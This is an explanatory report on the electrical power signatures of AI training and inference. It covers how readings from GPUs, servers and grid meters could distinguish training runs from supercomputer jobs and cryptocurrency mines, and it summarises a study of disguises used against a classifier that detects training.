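Large training jobs usually divide each batch of examples among many GPUs, and every step repeats the same stages. In the forward pass, each GPU runs its examples through the model and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to calculate the gradient, which is how much and in which direction to change each parameter. Both passes draw high power because they consist mostly of matrix multiplication. The backward pass takes longer because a typical layer needs two multiplications instead of one. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded a short interval of high power for the forward pass and a longer, more variable one for the backward pass.

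The GPUs then exchange gradients over the network so they can all apply the same average. GPUs that finish early wait for the slowest, and power falls. Finally, each GPU updates the parameters using a rule called the optimiser. The update takes little arithmetic for each number read from memory, so it should draw less power than the forward and backward passes.

The depth of the drop depends on the model and the software. Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, measured power ten times a second on a server with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs while fine-tuning existing models, or training them further on new data. One step of RoBERTa, a small language model, lasted about a second, with a slight dip in power between the two passes and a larger one at the end. During the larger dip, the GPUs still drew 75% of their rated power with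 RoBERTa, compared with 50% with GPT-NeoX and 20% with Flan-T5, which is as low as an idle GPU.

Other sources differ just as widely. *EasyRider* (2026) describes H100 power falling by 80% within milliseconds, while Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume an average drop of 30%. Software can overlap much of the exchange with computation by starting it before the backward pass finishes. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, attribute the power swings at a Meta site to the part of the exchange that doesn't overlap.

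The cycle can also last much longer than a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose power swings repeated at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. Some jobs run several forward and backward passes before each update, which adds faster swings within each cycle. At longer intervals, the job saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. In Wang and colleagues' traces, computation largely paused during each save, and power fell almost to the level of a GPU with a job loaded but nothing to compute.

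### One request for text

Inference uses only the forward pass. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which involves a lot of arithmetic. It then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the GPU reads the model's parameters from memory again but does little arithmetic with them.

In power traces recorded by Patel and colleagues, each request began with a spike, often above the GPU's rated power, followed by a longer period of lower and steadier power. For BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, the correlation between power and the activity of the GPU's matrix-multiplication units was 0.84 during prompt processing but only 0.14 during token generation. Longer prompts raised the peak, while longer answers only extended the period of lower power.

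A busy service handles requests in constantly changing batches. With a larger batch, the GPU does more arithmetic each time it reads the parameters, so token generation draws more power. Wang and colleagues found that power rose with the number of requests until the GPU reached its limit, after which extra requests increased waiting times but not power. The pattern of arrivals affected the shape of the trace more than any other factor they tested. Sparse or bursty arrivals let the GPU fall idle between requests, which widened the range of its power draw from about 20 watts to 1,100 watts and made the steepest changes about 20 times steeper.

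Inference can also produce a regular power pattern. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running, the requests started together and finished at similar times, and then new ones replaced them together. Power rose and fell with each replacement, at intervals close to the time one request took. Requests from public users are unlikely to be this closely in sync, but those from a company processing many similar documents might be.

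The prompt spikes can also be absent on some machines, because some services process prompts on one set of GPUs and generate tokens on another. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes the power draw of the token-generating GPUs as flat.

### Measurements on servers and in the cloud

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured the power draw of a server with eight H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. They took one reading a minute from the rack's power distribution unit.

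| Work | Average GPU utilisation | Median power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | – | 1.86 |
| Training an image classifier, batches of 512 | 36% | 4.68 |
| Training the same classifier, batches of 4,096 | 77% | 6.26 |
| Fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter language model | 93% | 7.92 |
| GPU stress test | 100% | 7.97 |
| GPU and processor stress test | 100% | 8.43 |

The server drew at most 8.42 kilowatts running the language model and 8.48 under a heavier stress test, well below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. An analyst who assumed that a busy server draws its rated power would underestimate the number of servers behind a meter by almost a fifth.

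These readings confirm that total power is a poor indicator of the type of workload. Changing only the batch size raised the classifier's power by a third, while power during language model fine-tuning and the GPU stress test differed by less than 1%.

Vercellino and colleagues took ten readings a second and recorded much finer detail. When they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model, power climbed for about three minutes while the job loaded, then fluctuated rapidly, with occasional periods of low activity. When they trained an image generator on 16 servers, power swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, especially when the job paused to test the model by generating images. For inference, a single server running another 70-billion-parameter model levelled off at about 2.8 kilowatts once it was receiving 25 prompts a second. Sixteen such servers would draw about 45 kilowatts, close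 to the peak of the image-generator job.

LLM-PowerTrace is much larger, with 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs on several generations of NVIDIA GPU, also recorded at ten readings a second. On newer GPUs, power changed more steeply during fine-tuning but more smoothly during inference. The two sets of runs are not fully comparable, because Wang and colleagues logged the GPU's instantaneous power for fine-tuning but a smoothed average for inference that weakens peaks shorter than a second. Some of the smoothness of inference may therefore come from this averaging.

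Patel and colleagues also obtained power readings from production clusters at a large cloud provider, taken every two seconds for whole rows of racks. Training clusters peaked at 97% of the power available to them, and inference clusters at 79%. The largest change within two seconds was 37.5% of available power for training and 9% for inference. Individual servers had similar peaks in both cases, so most of the difference between clusters came from how the servers' power draws combined. The operators in all these studies were measuring their own machines and had no reason to disguise the work.

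### Adding up 10,000 GPUs

Suppose that each of *N* GPUs fluctuates around its average power with standard deviation *σ*, and that the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. The variance of their total power is the sum of the individual variances plus a term for every pair, so the standard deviation of the total is

*σ*<sub>total</sub> = *σ* √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*).

This gives the square-root rule, *σ*√*N*, when the GPUs are independent (*ρ* = 0), and *σN* when they move exactly together (*ρ* = 1).

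If 10,000 H100s each spend half their time at 700 watts and half at 140, the 80% drop that *EasyRider* describes, then each GPU averages 420 watts with a standard deviation of 280. Together they average 4.2 megawatts.

| How the GPUs fluctuate | Standard deviation of the total | Share of average power |
|---|---|---|
| All in step | 2,800 kW | 67% |
| Ten separate jobs of 1,000 GPUs, each in step | 885 kW | 21% |
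| Correlation of 0.01 between every pair | 281 kW | 6.7% |
| Independent groups of eight | 79 kW | 1.9% |
| All independent | 28 kW | 0.7% |

The in-step total varies between 1.4 and 7 megawatts. Real sites are likely to fall between these extremes. For training, the size of each job matters more than the size of the site, because nothing synchronizes separate jobs. For inference, a large model often runs on several GPUs at once, and Wang and colleagues found that the power of these GPUs changes together. The units that vary independently are therefore groups of GPUs, each serving its own copy of the model.

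The square-root rule breaks down when servers are even slightly correlated, as they are when a surge of users affects all of them at once. In the row with a correlation of 0.01, the total fluctuates ten times as much as it would if the servers were independent. Patel and colleagues observed that prompt spikes on different copies of a model often don't coincide, which supports the idea that inference smooths out. But they didn't test whether the remaining fluctuation follows the square-root rule.

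The evidence for training is more direct. Vercellino and colleagues ran their two training jobs on up to 16 servers, or 64 GPUs, and the standard deviation of power grew in proportion to the number of servers. They calculated the standard deviation over the whole session, so it includes start-up and testing as well as the training steps. Ardestani and colleagues, whose 150-megawatt site had about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, report that swings in the power of individual GPUs add up to large swings for the whole data centre when most of the GPUs work on one job.

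They also found that the GPUs' peaks were milliseconds apart. If the GPUs' timing varied randomly with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, the combined swing of a one-second cycle would shrink by only 0.05%, while that of a cycle repeating 40 times a second would shrink by more than half. Slow cycles therefore shrink least when the GPUs' power draws are added together, which helps detectors at a facility's electricity meter but also worries grid operators.

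### Readings every minute or every hour

The power supplies in the Meta racks average their readings over one second, so even a perfectly synchronised once-a-second cycle doesn't show up in them. Slower cycles could still appear, although the monitoring system logs a value only every few seconds.

One-minute readings can show some pauses within a job as well as its start and end. If power falls by 80% for ten seconds during a checkpoint, the average for that minute drops by 13%, which should be visible if the load is otherwise steady. The average for the hour drops by only 0.2%.

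Over hours and days, the clearest remaining difference between training and inference is how steady their power demand is. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training at hourly resolution to a large, fairly constant industrial load, because one job can occupy thousands of GPUs for days or months. Inference demand rises and falls with users' daily and weekly activity.

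However, this difference is not reliable. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at an inference site and a training site in one-minute steps, combining their server measurements with usage patterns from real job and request logs. The inference site became busier after 9 a.m., quieter after 10 p.m. and quieter still at weekends. But the training site, which ran many small jobs for different users, also had a daily cycle.

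They summarised the variation as the ratio of peak power to average power. At each level of utilisation (the average share of servers in use), the two sites compared as follows:

| Average utilisation | Training site | Inference site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.21 |

Vercellino and colleagues report that the inference ratios were 9% lower on average, but nearly all of this difference comes from the 20% case. Power at busier sites flattened out whatever the work, because they ran short of free servers. Cooling also complicates the comparison. At the Meta site, it used more power in hot weather, so warm afternoons could give even a steady training run a daily cycle at the facility meter.

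A load that stays flat for weeks could be one large training run, a long queue of smaller jobs, or batch inference with no users waiting for responses. A strong daily cycle is evidence against a single large run occupying the whole site, but variation from other work could still hide a smaller run.

### Public traces

Researchers have far more public data on servers than on whole sites. Wang and colleagues compared LLM-PowerTrace with four earlier resources on AI energy or usage and found that only one, the MIT Supercloud dataset, included power readings over time. The Supercloud dataset records whatever jobs its users ran, so it doesn't allow controlled comparisons. Vercellino and colleagues have published their traces from up to 16 servers. LLM-PowerTrace covers at most four GPUs per fine-tuning run and has no readings from whole servers or facilities. Its creators promise to release the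 complete dataset once the paper is accepted for publication.

Companies with large sites release much less data. Patel and colleagues showed only part of their production data and scaled the numbers to keep the real ones confidential. Vercellino and colleagues note that a whole-facility training profile from several large cloud companies lasts only a few minutes and gives no absolute power. Ko and Zhu built an artificial load for their grid study because measurements from the newest generation of sites were not public. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also reports a lack of real-world data on these power fluctuations.

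Without such data, anyone testing a facility-level detector has to build a site's power trace by summing server traces. The result depends heavily on how closely synchronized they assume the servers are.

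## Recognising supercomputer jobs and cryptocurrency mining

Supercomputing centres are better placed than outside researchers to study this, because they can match power readings to a log of jobs. A supercomputer consists of hundreds or thousands of computers, called nodes, which many users share. A scheduler assigns nodes to each job and logs its owner, start time and program name. The name may not identify the program, because a compiler can call it "a.out" unless the user chooses another name. Administrators could inspect the program or trace it as it runs, but inspection is slow and tracing uses computing time.

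Supercomputer operators have reason to check what their users run. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) cites a 2014 case in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation supercomputer. Most users, though, have no reason to disguise their jobs, and all four main studies below assume that nobody does.

### Programs on one rack or one server

Copos and Peisert did their experiments between 2015 and 2017 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They put one meter on the supply to a rack of 36 nodes and recorded the current 120 times a second. They ran 12 test programs 50 times each, most of them imitating common scientific calculations. They cut the recordings into two-second windows and calculated 24 numbers describing the level and fluctuation of the current. They used these to train a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote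 on the answer.

Two programs finished too quickly to be usable. The other ten gave these results when each had the rack to itself:

| Program | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-system solver (AMG) | 100% | 100% |
| Plasma simulation (GTC) | 100% | 100% |
| Finite elements (MINIFE) | 100% | 100% |
| Fluid-dynamics solver (BT) | 94% | 97% |
| Fluid-dynamics solver (LU) | 89% | 100% |
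| Fluid-dynamics solver (SP) | 94% | 84% |
| Multigrid (MG) | 100% | 55% |
| Independent calculations (EP) | 51% | 76% |
| Conjugate gradient (CG) | 50% | 3% |
| Integer sort (IS) | 17% | 100% |

The classifier did best on programs that used a lot of power or had a distinctive rhythm. It often confused EP, which drew an almost constant current, with CG and BT. It found every run of the sorting program, but only because it also gave that label to parts of most other programs.

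Several jobs usually share a rack, so Copos and Peisert also tested mixtures, which they made by adding recordings together instead of running the programs at the same time. With ten other programs in the mixture, the classifier still recognised MINIFE with a precision and detection rate of about 93%, but other programs became much harder to recognise. The summed recordings differ from those of a shared rack because each one includes the idle current of all 36 nodes, so a sum of 11 recordings counts it 11 times. Copos and Peisert rescaled each window before classifying it, which may have removed much of this error.

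A random forest can only assign labels from its training set, so it would label an unfamiliar program as one of the ten in the table. Copos and Peisert accept this limit because 10 to 50 applications make up 60 to 80% of the work at many centres. They hoped that a job unlike any of the known programs would stand out as possible misuse, but they did not test a miner or any other program from outside the training set.

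In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (2021), Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues tried a similar method on a single IBM server. They wanted to help a scheduler match jobs to the available electricity, not to catch misuse. They measured the server's power draw at the wall socket 200 times a second while it ran six of the same test programs, one at a time. Their classifier gave each new piece of a trace the label of the most similar piece in its training data.

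The average F1 score was 98% when each program always ran in the same way. It fell to 85% for another version of the programs, which the group ran with varying numbers of parallel processes. The sorting program and EP again caused many of the errors. Scores improved when the group treated each number of processes as a separate class, so a user can make a program harder to recognise by changing how it runs, even without meaning to hide it. The tests were small, with four runs of each program for training and two for testing, and none included a program that was absent from the training data.

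### Neural networks on the MIT Supercloud

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster of NVIDIA V100 GPUs so that others could try to beat its scores. Every job trained a neural network, and the task was to identify which of 26 designs the network had.

The classifiers received one minute of readings from a GPU, about nine a second. The readings covered seven signals: power, two measures of utilisation, two of memory and two of temperature. A random forest did best, with 93.0% accuracy on a minute from the middle of each job. It used only 28 numbers: the variance of each signal and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much two signals rise and fall together. On the first minute of each job, no method exceeded 83.2%, perhaps because many jobs begin by loading and preparing data in similar ways.

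The study doesn't show how well power would work alone, though the variance of power was among the three most useful inputs to another of the group's models. The 93% may also be too high. The 3,430 jobs produced over 17,000 GPU traces, because many jobs used several GPUs, which often do nearly identical work. Tang and colleagues put 80% of the traces in the training set and 20% in the test set, but don't say whether they kept each job's traces in the same set. If they didn't, the classifier could have recognised some test traces from near-copies in its training data. Tang and colleagues also didn't test any design missing from the training set.

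### A year of jobs on Summit

Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, started without program names for the jobs. They used 2021 data from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where sensors recorded each node's power once a second. They averaged these readings over ten-second intervals and across all the nodes in each job.

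They described each job with 186 numbers, mostly counts of upward and downward power swings of various sizes in each quarter of the job. A neural network condensed these to ten numbers, and a clustering program grouped jobs whose ten numbers were close together. This produced 119 usable classes containing about 60,000 of the roughly 200,000 jobs. They left out the rest, including clusters of fewer than 50 jobs and clusters that mixed different patterns.

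Each class describes the shape of a power trace, such as high and steady or low with frequent spikes. Different programs can share a shape, and one program can produce several shapes. *Minos* (2026) also groups workloads by behaviour. It covers 18 workloads on GPU clusters and uses the groups to predict power use with an average error of 4%.

Karimi and colleagues then trained a second neural network to assign new jobs to the classes. It was 93% accurate with 17 classes and 86% accurate with all 119. But it used the same ten numbers as the clustering, so these scores measure how well it reproduced the group's own classes, not whether it could identify a program. They also exclude the 70% of jobs that had no class.

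Accuracy was less dependable when the group trained the classifier on earlier months and tested it on later ones:

| Months of training data | Known classes | Next week | Next month | Next three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 76% | 71% | 66% |
| 3 | 80 | 79% | 81% | 66% |
| 6 | 96 | 90% | 82% | 64% |
| 9 | 96 | 87% | 92% | 49% |
| 11 | 118 | 76% | 58% | – |

More training data did not reliably help, and after three months the classifier got at least a third of the jobs wrong, even though they all belonged to classes it had been trained on.

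This is the only one of the four studies that tested its classifier on unfamiliar types of job. The classifier measured how far a job lay from the centre of each known class, and labelled it "unknown" if the nearest centre was too far away. It handled jobs from unseen classes correctly 82 to 91% of the time. A conference paper on the same work, *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (2024), gives a figure of over 85%. Every few months, staff would look through the unknown jobs and decide whether any formed a new class.

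This procedure suits a centre that wants to keep track of its power use. It would be poorly suited to flagging misuse, because most of the 200,000 jobs fitted none of the 119 classes. If the classifier labelled half of those unmatched jobs "unknown", staff would have about 70,000 jobs a year to investigate.

### Why mining draws steady power

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. A mining machine combines a summary of the block with a trial number and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. If the output is below a target, the miner wins new bitcoin. If not, the machine tries another number.

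Every trial uses the same operations, and none depends on the result of another. Unlike GPUs in a training run, the machines don't need to wait for one another or exchange results, so they can hash at full speed for as long as they are on. A mine's load is therefore roughly the number of machines running times the power of each, plus fans and cooling. EP has much the same structure as mining, so its nearly constant current is a useful comparison.

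Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that can only compute Bitcoin's hash function. A machine built from these chips typically draws around 3 kilowatts and cannot be used to train AI models. An inspector who could see the machines could identify them without a power trace.

GPU miners are harder to recognise because the same card can switch between mining and training models. They mine other currencies, some of which use hash functions that need a lot of memory access to reduce the advantage of specialised chips. A GPU running one of these functions spends much of its time waiting for memory, so it may draw well below its rated power. Ether was the largest of these currencies until the Ethereum network stopped using mining in September 2022.

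A cryptocurrency mine can look just like a large training run in 15-minute meter data because both draw a steady load day and night, but the two differ most clearly in when they stop.

### When it pays a mine to switch off

A miner's revenue depends on the hashprice, which is the expected income per day from one trillion hashes a second. If the hashprice is *H* dollars and a machine uses *e* joules per trillion hashes, the machine covers its electricity cost as long as the price per megawatt-hour is below

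1000*H* / (0.024*e*).

At a hashprice of $0.15, a machine that uses 30 joules breaks even at an electricity price of $208 per megawatt-hour, and an older one that uses 60 joules breaks even at $104. A mine with both kinds would shut down in two stages as electricity became more expensive. If the hashprice halved, both thresholds would also halve.

Majumder (2026), in *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners*, analysed hourly data from three zones of the Texas grid in 2021 and 2022. Mining load stayed close to its maximum until the electricity price passed a threshold, which was higher when the hashprice was higher. Above that threshold, a 10% rise in the electricity price reduced mining load by about 3% at the median hashprice, about 5% at the lower quartile, and almost nothing at the upper quartile.

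Transmission charges give Texas miners a second reason to switch off. The state divides the cost of its transmission network among large users according to how much power they draw during the grid's peak in each month from June to September. Majumder, Aravena and Xie (2024) calculated in *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets* that a 500-megawatt mine running at full load during those peaks would pay $29.76 million a year, or about $60 per kilowatt.

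Nobody knows in advance which afternoon will set the monthly peak, but most peaks fall between 4 and 6 p.m. A mine that switches off for those two hours on all 122 days loses 244 hours of mining. With the 30-joule machine, a hashprice of $0.15 and electricity at 3 cents a kilowatt-hour, a typical contract price for large Texas miners, it gives up about $43 of profit per kilowatt and saves $60. An AI company that values an hour of GPU time at $2, and whose GPUs each draw about a kilowatt including cooling, would give up about $480 to save the same $60. On the same assumptions, the price of electricity would have to reach $2,000 per megawatt-hour before the company would benefit from stopping.

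The Texas data fit this reasoning. Majumder estimated that in summer 2021, mining load between noon and 7 p.m. was about 9% lower than it would otherwise have been, and that in summer 2022 it was about 39% lower. Majumder and colleagues found that miners also cut back in June and September, when day-ahead prices were not especially high, which suggests they were avoiding the peak charge.

### Finding a mine in hourly readings

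These habits are visible in hourly readings. In Majumder and colleagues' data for April to October 2022, the mining load of one zone averaged 371 megawatts with a standard deviation of 71. Its skewness was −3.57, meaning the load was usually near the top of its range and occasionally dropped far below that. Demand on the whole grid had a skewness of 0.67, with occasional high peaks.

Mining demand also tended to fall as summer days got hotter (a correlation of −0.40), while demand on the whole grid rose (0.89) because Texans were using air conditioning. The correlation for mining became weakly positive between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., when miners had little reason to switch off and hotter nights meant more cooling. *High Resolution Modeling and Analysis of Cryptocurrency Mining's Impact on Power Grids* (2022) plots the mining load of a single Texas county over a week in July 2022 and describes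 repeated reductions.

An analyst with a year of hourly readings from an unknown site could compare them with public records of electricity prices and grid demand. A load that is usually flat, but drops when prices are high and on the afternoons most likely to set a monthly peak, is more likely to be a mine than a training run. But other flexible industries also behave this way, and large Texas users were already cutting back at likely peaks in 2015, before the growth in mining. Better evidence would be a load that drops at an electricity price that moves with the hashprice, since operators of factories and AI data centres have no reason to follow the hashprice.

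The analyst would have to look at the threshold itself. Majumder and colleagues found no significant correlation between miners' daily energy use and short-term changes in the price of bitcoin, so an analyst who looked for one would have missed the mines in their data.

This is still an inference from known mines. Both Texas studies started with loads that the grid operator had already classed as large and flexible, and both used totals for whole zones, so they give no detection or false-alarm rate for a single site. The operator has reported that individual mines respond differently to the same conditions. A mine with efficient machines might hardly respond when the hashprice is high. Testing the method would require readings from many named sites, but the Texas data are confidential, and a lawsuit in 2024 stopped a federal survey of miners' electricity use.

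An operator who wanted to pass off AI training as mining could also copy the pattern. Pausing for the 244 summer hours would reduce the year's computing time by 2.8%, plus the time needed to stop and restart the job. Following electricity prices would add more pauses. A price response is therefore good evidence that an honest operator's load is not a training run, but much weaker evidence if the operator is trying to hide one.

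### Mining on someone else's computer

A covert miner uses a computer that belongs to an employer, a university or a stranger, and the owner pays for the electricity. The owner controls the machine and can inspect it, so power is only one of the available clues.

There is little evidence on detecting covert mining from power data. Copos and Peisert gave mining as a reason for their work but had no mining recordings. Presser's 2022 study, *Towards Real-Time Classification of HPC Workloads via Out-of-Band Telemetry*, aimed to detect malicious jobs but had no examples to test, according to Karimi and colleagues. Rahman and Tajdari had 36 mining runs, but used them among the innocent cases for a GPU classifier meant to detect AI training.

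Gangwal and colleagues used processor counters, which tally events such as completed instructions and fetches from main memory. They trained two kinds of classifier on these counts, a random forest and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. Counters have an advantage when a miner and a scientific program both draw steady power, since the two may still carry out very different mixtures of instructions. But collecting the counts requires running software on the machine.

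Gangwal and colleagues predicted that miners might throttle their mining to avoid detection. Throttling cuts expected income in proportion to speed, so a miner who uses 20% of a machine gives up 80% of what it could earn. A miner who had to pay for the hardware would lose money this way, but a covert miner has almost no costs and still profits from every hash. Someone with access to five machines could use 20% of each and earn as much as from one machine at full speed. Throttling probably also makes a power meter less useful for detection, because a small, steady extra load changes the level of a trace but hardly affects its shape.

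### The West Midlands mine

In May 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided a unit on an industrial estate in Sandwell, expecting to find a cannabis farm. They had heard that many people were visiting at different times of day, had seen wiring and ventilation ducts, and had detected a lot of heat with a drone. Inside, officers found about 100 computers mining bitcoin. The electricity network company established that the miners had bypassed the supply and stolen thousands of pounds' worth of power.

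The police relied on heat rather than a power trace, but the two are closely related because nearly all the electricity that lamps or computers use becomes heat. Cannabis growers also run powerful equipment that needs ventilation, and some steal electricity too. The clues were therefore good evidence of heavy electricity use but could not show what the electricity was for.

Readings over several days might have worked better, because growers usually keep their plants in darkness for 12 hours a day to make them flower, whereas a mine can run around the clock. But a grower could also keep the total load steady by lighting two rooms in turn. In Sandwell, the customer's meter would have been little use anyway, because the stolen electricity bypassed it. To detect the theft from readings alone, the network company would have had to compare the power leaving a local substation with the total on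 the meters of the customers it supplied.

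## Detecting training from a GPU's own sensor readings

A GPU's built-in sensors give more evidence of what it is computing than heat or a customer's electricity meter, because they track the chip's activity as well as its power. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether these readings are enough to distinguish AI training from other workloads. Once a second, they recorded the GPU's power draw, its temperature, how busy its processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data entered and left the card. Power is only one of these nine readings, so the results don't show how well a power meter alone could identify training.

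NVIDIA's standard management software already provides all nine, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the GPU. By comparison, Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, a system that reads much more detailed counters, makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

They made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, ranging from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 were inference. In the other 185, the GPU was either idle or doing other work, such as mining, scientific calculation or video rendering. They disguised 421 of the training runs. Each run used at most eight GPUs, all in one server.

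### How the classifier works

Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into 30-second windows and summarised each window in 166 numbers. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, such as the average and range, with 13 for each reading. Another 15 compare power, memory use and processor activity with their values 1 to 20 seconds earlier, which helps reveal repeating patterns. The rest include how fast memory use grows, how long the GPU sits idle and how power relates to memory. A random forest of 400 decision trees then estimates the probability that the GPU is training.

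One reading a second is too slow to follow a training cycle that repeats every second, so the classifier has to rely on slower patterns and on combinations of readings. The random forest was 98.2% accurate, compared with 89.8% for a simpler method that adds up the evidence from each number separately.

Average activity is also a poor guide to whether a GPU is training. In a separate test on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari measured how many operations the GPU performed for each byte it moved to or from memory. Of 286 set-ups that were not training, 101 fell within the range typical of training.

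They expect energy to be the hardest feature to disguise. Because of the backward pass, training on a piece of text should use about three times as much energy as inference on it. But the sensors don't show how much text the GPU processed, so a GPU running inference on three times as much text could use the same energy as one that is training. The energy required limits how much training an operator can do, but energy readings alone can't show that training took place.

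### Accuracy on new runs and new hardware

The classifier had a 98.9% detection rate and a 3.06% false-alarm rate on runs it had not seen before. Rahman and Tajdari calculated these rates from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so the rates must include most of the disguised runs, even though the two present them as a baseline without disguises. That makes the result more impressive, although the classifier had usually learned from other examples of the same disguises.

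How well the classifier worked on unfamiliar GPU models depended on how varied its training data was. A classifier trained on one data-centre GPU model was consistently over 90% accurate on the others. One trained on a consumer card was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs, which is worse than guessing. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.8% accurate every time.

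This last test withheld the hardware but not the programs. Many of the same programs had run on the other eight GPU models, so the classifier had probably seen similar work before. A separate test on undisguised runs withheld one workload at a time, and accuracy averaged 97.6%.

### False alarms among 10,000 GPUs

As with the 10,000 recordings in the earlier example, checking one 30-second window from each of 10,000 GPUs, 100 of them running undeclared training, would produce about 99 correct flags and 303 false ones. Each GPU produces 120 windows an hour, so the other 9,900 GPUs would set off about 36,000 false alarms an hour. A regulator would have to combine the windows, perhaps by flagging a GPU only if most of its windows in an hour looked like training. This would remove almost all the false alarms if the errors were random from one window to the next. But an inference job that looks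 like training in one window may well look like training in the next. In the worst case, the same 303 GPUs would cause every false alarm, and combining their windows would not clear any of them.

It is unclear which case is closer to the truth. Rahman and Tajdari also state that a classifier trained on all nine models was 100% accurate on new, undisguised work. This is hard to reconcile with a 3.06% false-alarm rate. They disguised only training runs, so every false alarm came from undisguised work. Both figures could be right if the 100% refers to whole runs rather than individual windows, in which case combining windows would work well.

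### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari played both the verifier and an operator trying to hide training. In each of five rounds, they designed new disguises, tested them against the existing classifier, and then retrained it with examples of those disguises. This produced 20 families of disguise. A real operator might invent a disguise the verifier has never seen, so they also left out each family in turn, trained the classifier on other families, and tested it on the omitted one.

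The table shows the range of detection rates in each round.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Before retraining | Retrained without that family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU is | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
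| 4 | Spreading the work over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier detected a family 100% of the time once its training data included that family. It detected unseen families 95.2% of the time on average if the operator didn't know how the classifier worked, and 92.2% when the average includes the two fifth-round families.

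The family of disguises that was hardest to detect, at 42.6%, combined that knowledge with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a few added parameters, and mixed the fine-tuning with a lot of inference. This result matters less for a rule about very large training runs than for one that covers any change to a model. But an operator might not need inside knowledge to have a good chance of evading detection. One of the first disguises only kept the GPU less busy, and the classifier detected it 59.1% of the time when it had not seen that disguise before.

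Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the verifier has the advantage, especially when training uses several GPUs. The results for several GPUs are less conclusive than they look, because the four families are variations on two third-round methods. When the researchers left one family out, the classifier could still learn from similar ones. They did not test large training runs, which use thousands of GPUs across many servers, or disguises that rewrite the low-level code running on the GPU.

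They argue that hiding a very large run would be uneconomic, but they did not measure how much each disguise slowed training. The slowdown can be estimated for some disguises. In the most extreme version of one, the GPU was idle 95% of the time, so a run would need about 20 times as many GPU-hours. In another, the GPU processed up to 20 batches of inference for every batch of training. At that ratio, training gets about 13% of the GPU's work if the batches are the same size and a training batch takes three times as much arithmetic as an inference batch.

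The second disguise could be much cheaper for a company with many users. Training would take longer, but little computation would be wasted because the company would have to do the inference anyway. The classifier detected this family 87.3% of the time when the classifier's own training data included no examples of it.

Some disguises could also be detected from power use outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to record a desktop computer's total power during 49 runs. Excluding the GPU, the computer drew about 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under four kinds of disguise that kept its main processor busy. The GPU's sensors did not register this extra load. The load may be harder to spot in a data centre, where other jobs also use the main processors.

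### Whether the readings are genuine

All these detection rates hold only if the readings are real. An operator whose own software delivers the readings could forge them and wouldn't need any of the 20 disguises. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that even the H100 has no built-in log that would reveal tampering.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a monitoring system would need. The monitor must read the sensors through a path that the operator cannot alter. The GPU must sign the readings and mark them as fresh, so nobody can replace them or replay old ones. The hardware must also check that the monitoring program is the approved version, since an operator could otherwise substitute one that labels everything as inference. Rahman and Tajdari assumed these protections in their experiments but did not build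 or test them.

Existing security features may not be strong enough. Monfared and colleagues cite repeated attacks on the protected areas that processors provide for sensitive programs, and note that NVIDIA does not claim its version can withstand advanced physical attacks. A verifier could instead use its own power probe, as Gargiulo and Kulp did.

### Timing a GPU's answers

Monfared and colleagues tried to do without the GPU's reported readings. In their method, a verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it takes to arrive. Other work on the GPU competes with the puzzle for the same parts of the chip, so a busy GPU should take longer to answer than an idle one.

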